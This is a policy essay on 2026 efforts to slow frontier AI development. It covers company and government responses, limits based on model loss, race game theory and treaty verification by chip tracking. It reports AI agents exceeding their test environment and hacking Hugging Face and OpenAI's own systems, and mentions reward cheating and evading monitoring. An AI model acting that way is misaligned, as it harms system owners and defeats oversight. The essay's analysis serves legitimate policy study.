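Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. He writes that studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but people could also have used the six months to start writing laws and working out how to inspect a training run, neither of which requires a powerful model. Three years later, many of the companies' employees were asking for tools of that kind.

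### July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a security evaluation its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Altman called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. On 26 August OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and that the one mainly responsible was a research model it had never released.

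One week after the first disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). This was a much smaller request than the one in 2023. The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask their employers to stop anything (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

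A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made on the first day lists 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Most of the pressure in 2023 had come from outside the leading companies, but some now came from people who could influence what those companies trained. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios.

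The incident took longer to become a major public issue. The writer Jasmine Sun recalls on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people knew about it in mid-August, but that data centres worried them and their politicians far more. That changed as reports came out that the attack had been much worse than people first thought. On 3 September, lawmakers called the behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

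Then Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his warning about superintelligence, which reached people who had never followed AI safety. Sun mentions that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

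The first of Amodei's three steps was to place outside evaluators inside each AI company, much as government supervisors already work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic asked governments to require this step of other companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that laws take time and that companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

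### How rivals and governments answered

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis expressed support too.

An endorsement from a company that is behind is weak evidence of a change of heart, because the company can catch up more easily if the leaders slow down. Musk had also supported a pause in 2023, when he had no frontier model, and then started building one. Altman's reply is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI was one of the two leaders and promised to do something specific.

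Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and according to ChinaTalk he called the idea a conspiracy. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had addressed their request to the US government, but their employers responded more favourably than the president did.

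David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, pointed out that companies worried about the pace were already free to slow down. He is right about each company acting alone, since no law obliges Anthropic to train a larger model next month. But his point does not cover an agreement among companies, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Outsiders can still fairly judge the companies by how much they have used their freedom to slow down individually.

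On 29 September the White House published an accord signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and by OpenAI's president. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

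The agreement also has no provisions on speed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in a small newsletter suspicious of the companies, notes that the 308-word text has no deadlines or penalties. Every signatory already had the controls it describes, according to the article, and Anthropic had asked for much more earlier that month. Signing therefore required little change from any company, though one that wants binding rules may reasonably sign a weak agreement when the president offers nothing else.

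### The proposals of November

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and let the government block models that failed independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

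Greg Casar, who sponsored the House bill to ban superintelligence, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei had asked for laws, but Amodei wants them to control the approach to more powerful AI, while Casar wants to permanently ban the most powerful kind.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which could be raised as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what their models are doing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*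 (2026). Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. The proposal left open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Pachocki had published the company's figures on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to more than 45% (e^−0.8).

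Small changes in loss can therefore go with large changes in ability. Pachocki says that the recent models' abilities in hacking and mathematics emerged as the loss fell below 0.8, but he stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. This makes a limit hard to set, because whoever sets it would have to choose a number without knowing what a model just inside it could do.

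On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit by itself. Companies first train a model to predict text and then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. This second stage can make a model much more capable without changing the loss recorded after the first. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this matters:

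| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to manipulate the measure. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. He would combine outside auditors, delays before companies use new models for their own research, tests of finished models, and tests of whether those models can evade monitoring.

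His objections are good, but OpenAI had not proposed using perplexity alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki had already conceded that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI calculated its figures on private company code, so outsiders can't check them.

Limits on training computation might not work either. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's law uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model, so a limit set at that level could miss most of these models.

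### What the companies did

Most of the costly actions came from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Action | Company | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Both have begun, with less access than promised |
| Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI | In September, then resumed |
| Delay the first stage of training for the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |
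| Wait before using a new model to build its successors | Anthropic | 14 days |
| Move staff from capabilities to safety and security | Anthropic | Dozens moved, with more than 100 others to follow |
| Publish loss figures | OpenAI and Anthropic | November and December |

The evaluators may matter most, because they could tell the public whether a company is doing the other things it has announced. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI in *AI #197* as allowing "at least some form" of evaluators, but also reports that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects cannot give much assurance about the rest.

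OpenAI says it paused in September for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. 80,000 Hours described a pause of a few weeks, which may be the same one. A company that has just found it can't contain its models has practical reasons to pause, so this is only modest evidence that appeals persuaded anyone.

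Anthropic says no incident prompted its six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead China. The 2023 letter asked everyone to pause for 26 weeks.

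The actual delay will probably be shorter than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if its security and alignment are not good enough by January, and says it has already used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

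Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for everyone. A company that used each model to help build a better one every 60 days would produce about six models a year. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle would reduce that to about five, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to between two and three. Both figures exaggerate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

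### What did not change

Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic also went ahead with its computing deals, which Calvin had criticised. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share offering in history. Eleven days later, it announced that it had delayed its next training run.

Global News reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause protects the public from misuse but does little about the danger that Amodei says worries him most, which is AI speeding up its own development inside the company. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above anything the company sells. Capabilities were still rising quickly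 while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

He wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast, so the releases do not show that he broke his word. But it is hard to measure how much slower Anthropic is moving than it otherwise would, and a company could use that uncertainty to claim credit for a slowdown that barely happened.

### Why they moved when they did

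If argument alone had changed the companies' behaviour, they would probably have slowed down in 2023, when their leaders publicly accepted that AI might cause extinction. The main arguments have changed little since then, but the evidence that models can deceive people, attack computers and speed up research has grown. Argument probably still affected how people interpreted this evidence. Without years of warnings about losing control of AI, many people might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure.

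The July incident explains the timing better. If companies were responding to it, they would act soon afterwards, concentrate on security and monitoring, and relax if a long period passed without another serious case. The first two predictions fit what Anthropic and OpenAI did. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment, so it would be expected to take similar precautions. But AI research began to accelerate in the same summer, and Amodei cites both developments, so their effects are hard to separate.

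The influence of public opinion is harder to assess. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, about 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Most Americans wanted safety rules more than a year before the companies did anything to slow down.

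But people may care more about the issue now, even if their answers have not changed. Sun says anger over data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled agents and brought together groups that had distrusted each other. In October campaigners launched Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash that gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress in November.

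If companies respond to political pressure, they should offer more when those in power demand more. In September, under a president opposed to new rules, they signed an accord without penalties. Less than four weeks after the Democrats' victory, Amodei published his outline for binding legislation and OpenAI published its proposed limits. This timing is consistent with political pressure, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown two months before the election. According to AI Central, in September OpenAI also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, which looks more like a response to politics than to a research finding.

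Karpf's explanation is commercial interest. Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down, and he thinks the rules it favours would help it stay ahead. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise called the companies' safety campaign a way to shut out competitors with compliance costs. If they are right, we would expect companies to prefer measures that cost their rivals more, and to lose interest in restraint once they fall behind.

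Some of the evidence fits Karpf's view. The companies chose their own steps, which were small, and better security also protects commercially valuable models. A delay by Anthropic alone fits less well, because it gives OpenAI and Google time to catch up. The delay could be an investment in Anthropic's reputation, which might help it win rules that bind everyone, but if every sacrifice counts as an investment, nothing a company does could count against the theory. Commercial interest seems to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 90 better than it explains why Anthropic delayed at all.

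The effect of the resignations is even less certain. Amodei's essay came soon after Coxon's post, but Altman says OpenAI was already discussing a slower pace, and Amodei doesn't list the resignation among his reasons. Executives rarely admit to acting under staff pressure, so that omission proves little. Anthropic has moved more than 100 people towards safety and security, which is the kind of change the critics wanted and the kind executives would offer if they feared losing staff. Coxon probably had more effect through publicity, because he reached voters and legislators whom the employees' statement had not.

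January will provide a better test of these explanations. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. If OpenAI or Google is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be strong evidence against Karpf's view. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators' help to tell whether it did so because the safeguards were ready or because it was afraid of falling behind.

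## Can rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

Fear of falling behind can keep a developer racing even when its leaders believe the race may end in disaster. Whether they keep racing depends on how large they think the danger is and how much they trust their rivals to stop too. A small game with invented numbers shows how these two beliefs jointly affect that decision.

### Why a worried developer may still race

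Two developers each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gains 3, and if both race, each gains 1. A developer that races alone gains 4 and leaves the other with nothing. But if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 10, whoever caused it. Subtracting the expected loss of 10*p* gives these payoffs:

| What happens | Your payoff | At *p* = 0.05 | At *p* = 0.2 |
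|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race, rival pauses | 4 − 10*p* | 3.5 | 2 |
| You pause, rival races | 0 − 10*p* | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 − 10*p* | 0.5 | −1 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (3.5 against 3) or races (0.5 against −0.5). So both race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

At 20%, pausing is better if the rival pauses (3 against 2). But racing is still better if the rival races (−1 against −2), because the rival has already put everyone in danger and a second racer doesn't add to the danger. This is a stag hunt, like the one Landemore describes. If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*), so pausing is better when *q* is above one half.

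By the same calculation, a developer should pause if *p* × *q* is greater than 0.1, where *p* is its estimate of the risk of disaster and *q* is the chance it gives that its rival will stop. A developer that puts the risk at 5% will race even if it trusts its rival completely. One that is certain of disaster will still race if it sees less than a 10% chance that its rival will stop.

Argument and alarming incidents can raise the risk that leaders perceive (*p*), and verification can raise their confidence in a rival (*q*). Neither is enough alone, but with more of one, less of the other is needed. At a perceived risk of 50%, a developer needs only 20% confidence in its rival.

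Verification also helps by exposing cheating early. Suppose a developer that pauses would notice a racing rival soon enough to restart and gain 0.5 instead of nothing. At a risk of 20%, pausing would then be worthwhile if the developer saw at least a one-third chance that its rival would pause too, instead of one half.

Persuasion has to reach both sides. If Washington puts the risk at 20% but believes Beijing puts it at 5%, it will expect Beijing to race and will race too.

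The game assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk by more than ten percentage points, for instance because each cut corners to beat the other, pausing alone would be the better choice.

### What published models add

In "Racing to the precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model an AI race in which each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the winner's choice sets the risk for everyone. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates the model, which measures a team's capability against the speed it would have to give up to make its AI completely safe.

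If all the teams can see how capable the others are, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, the share of the prize that a loser misses. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. In a winner-takes-all race (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.2 would be 20% safe, leaving an 80% risk of disaster. If losers kept half the prize, the risk would fall to 60%. A promise to share the profits of AI could therefore make a race safer without anyone agreeing to slow down.

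Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that are considering a moratorium on superintelligence. They work at KU Leuven in Belgium, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up speed but causes no catastrophe. The model has four possible outcomes:

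- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The outcome depends on how costly a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely, which the model sets at 1. Putting two evenly matched states into the formulas gives these thresholds:

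| Situation | Cost above which each will pause if the other does | Cost above which each will pause regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

This looks encouraging, since most governments would presumably consider extinction more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. But the last column depends on the model's odd assumption that a state that "pauses" can still win the race, and that if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, its best response to a racing rival under the formulas would be to race, however terrible the catastrophe, as in the small game.

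*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches that bleaker conclusion. If a disaster would harm a developer that waits as much as one that races, waiting offers no protection. A higher risk therefore deters no one and only widens the range of cases in which rational players race at an expected loss. In the small game, mutual racing becomes a loss once the risk exceeds 10%, but a developer that expects its rival to race will still race too.

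This is a strong argument against relying on fear alone, but it doesn't show that an agreement would fail, because an agreement changes what each side expects the other to do. A state can also change those expectations by how it acts. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that assumes its rival will race regardless may be helping to cause it.

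The benefit of a rule to slow AI development depends heavily on every company following it, according to a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In the model, three laboratories take AI from automating software engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three follow the same limit on the share of computing power they put into research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the limit, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

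Gan presents these numbers as illustrations and assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the remaining danger. If the research removed none, a slower pace could add to the danger by leaving people exposed to risky systems for longer. The case for pacing therefore depends on what researchers can learn in the extra time, as Amodei also accepts.

The models seem to lead to different conclusions about transparency. In "Racing to the precipice," knowing more about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every advance at once would slow down to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results differ partly because teams in "Racing to the precipice" choose once and cannot react, so seeing a close rival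 only tempts them to cut corners. Developers who can respond to one another over months need to know whether the other side is cheating.

### What inspectors could check

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, according to *The Closing Window*. A few factories make almost all of the most advanced chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for key equipment, such as the extreme ultraviolet machines that print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to their buyers. Chips already in use would be harder to find, especially smuggled ones that appear in no sales records.

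Large data centres are difficult to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, but not what its chips were doing.

To find out whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, inspectors would need access to the building or to devices attached to the chips. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging results, while a finished model can run on a few, so the traffic between chips gives some indication of which they are doing. A device could also log how many operations a job has used.

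Chips could help prove where they are. A computer at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. A chip that failed the test could shut itself down.

*The Closing Window* says that monitoring devices must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments before rivals can rely on them. Until then, inspectors could stay on site. As a last resort, each side could switch off its chips and let the other confirm it, but this would also stop anyone from running existing AI on them.

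### The draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would combine most of these checks. The United States and China would lead an executive council that could also include other powerful countries. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The United States and China could also each gather their own evidence, since neither would rely entirely on an international organisation.

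The treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, all 16 would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A secret project on one small cluster would therefore be very slow.

A large data centre could break the ban much faster. At the same speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, so inspectors would need to watch continuously rather than visit once a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a quick breakout, but their treaty keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. This makes the treaty more acceptable but gives everyone less warning than destroying the chips and the factories would, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild.

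The treaty's restrictions on research would affect fairly few people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Companies training medium-sized models could use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

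The treaty would eventually have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if China paused too, the two would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect most states to join once the United States and China had agreed. To bring in the rest, they propose starting with incentives, such as access to computing for permitted uses, and then moving to export controls and sanctions.

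They accept that neither government would sign this now, so they propose reaching it in stages. Governments would first exchange information and build confidence, then add the more demanding restrictions as political support grew. Much of the early work would be useful even without a ban, because a government that only wants to slow AI down also needs to know where the chips are. The restrictions could end once researchers had a record of several years of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked, and once strong controls on misuse were in place.

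Critics may worry that tracking chips and interviewing scientists would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That danger is serious, but governments could still abuse the new powers. A government could use a list of AI researchers to intimidate the people on it, and courts in China would offer them little protection.

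### Why governments may lose the option

*The Closing Window*, written by one of the draft's authors in August 2026, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. It identifies changes that would make this harder and grades how easily people could undo them. A government that refuses inspections may change its mind, but chips that have spread to many countries are difficult to collect, and it is almost impossible to make people forget a better training method.

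The most important change would come when someone builds a model that is itself too dangerous to use. Until then, governments can control training and leave people free to run existing models. After that, they would have to control who runs the dangerous one. Even if a company deleted it, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and even the largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

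*The Closing Window* counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful successor, even if it could do little harm directly. By that definition, the easiest time for a treaty may already have passed. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. A treaty signed now might have to cover how the leading companies use their models, as well as what they train next. Covering use would be much more intrusive, but it would be easier while a few companies still keep those models on their own servers.

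Nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, and *The Closing Window* gives this as a reason to act early. Its recommendations are fairly modest compared with a halt. Governments would fund monitoring devices, require companies to report their models' abilities, and encourage people to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips.

The trends are real, even if a sceptic could say that people who want a treaty will always claim that time is running out. Contrary to what realists might expect, governments that wait would face a harder choice later, with more potential cheats, if better methods keep making dangerous models cheaper.

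### Four objections

**Better methods need fewer chips.** *The Closing Window* gives estimates that the computation needed to train a given model falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. At the slow rate, someone could train it within the draft's limit of 10²⁴ just over four years from now, and at the fast rate, little more than one year from now. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

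A treaty could slow this decline considerably, since researchers need chips to test new methods and would have fewer of them. But if AI systems did most of the research, interviews with human scientists would reveal much less. The objection is weakest against a pause of a year or two, particularly if the slower estimates are right.

Nobody can measure AI self-improvement, because an AI agent designing its successor uses the same kind of computation as an agent answering a customer. Counting training runs would miss this work.

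Inspectors could measure what goes into the research instead. Gan's common rule limits the share of its computing that a company may use for capability research, and an inspector with access to the company's systems could check roughly how much went to outside customers. Companies would try to relabel research as something else. A required wait before a company uses a new model internally would be easier to check, because it depends on a date and on who has been given access. These measures would limit research only crudely, but that might be enough if both sides were slowing down by a wide margin.

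**Governments would run secret projects.** Washington and Beijing both have military sites they would not want foreigners to enter. Each would suspect the other of hiding chips, even if neither was. The dispute over inspections in the test-ban talks shows how easily secrecy and suspicion can limit an agreement.

The best argument that rivals could catch cheating is that a cheat would have to hide the chips, electricity, staff and results all at once. If an inspectorate had five independent sources of information, each with a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the project would have only a 17% chance of staying hidden that year (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The sources would not be fully independent, because a capable government would try to defeat all of them together. But enemies can agree to inspections of sensitive sites. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, under which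 Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their distrust.

**Enforcement could mean war.** The draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then lets countries disrupt a forbidden project in other ways. *The Closing Window* accepts that this might require military force in extreme cases. Bombing a data centre would be dangerous even in a small country. A threat to bomb one in China or the United States could end in nuclear war, so the other side might not believe the threat.

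Supporters reply that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also be frightened enough to enforce the rules. They may be right, but governments feared a North Korean bomb and did not go to war to prevent it. A better reply is that the two leading powers would not need to threaten each other with force. If one cheated and inspectors noticed quickly, the other could resume development, and the cheat would gain little. That penalty works well when both sides prefer a shared pause, as in the stag hunt, but not when one government wants to race anyway. It also does nothing about a third country that neither power can restrain peacefully.

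### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Their last official dialogue on AI before this year was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

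At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which both mention exchanging views on risks and benefits. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI."

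The incident channel could be useful soon. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into companies this summer, the first country's government would have no clear way to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche makes this point in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who would answer on each side.

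At the end of the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said America led by a year or more and that he did not want to open up American technology to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presented the agreement as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of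 military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

This agreement may still help, because each side has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. But it is a poor test of whether they could agree to slow down, since neither side has to give up a more capable model.

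American policy on chips also makes verification harder in some ways. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected. Such controls may preserve the American lead, but they give Chinese companies a stronger reason to obtain their own chips, whereas *The Closing Window* favours having more people rent them. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it may legally buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track new chips through a few factories in countries friendly to Washington.

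Amodei and others in the United States want a larger lead so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, yet Americans keep finding new signs that China is catching up.

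A larger US lead might also make China less willing to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, when the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty, two equal states will each pause if the other does, provided that losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one state leads by 0.2, the other will match its pause only if losing control would be more than about 3.6 times as bad. With a lead that reassures Washington, Beijing would therefore pause only if it expected a much worse catastrophe. An agreement could offset this by promising the trailing state a share of the benefits, but Trump has said he is not looking to share.

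Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that only confidence in the American lead allows Trump to talk. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, which seems right as long as Trump opposes any international limit on the technology. The published accounts of the talks mention no limits on chips or training runs.

The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida. A written definition of an AI incident would make the new channel more useful. *The Closing Window* recommends that the two sides exchange the locations of their large data centres. This would reveal little that satellite images don't already show, and would give future inspectors an initial list of sites.
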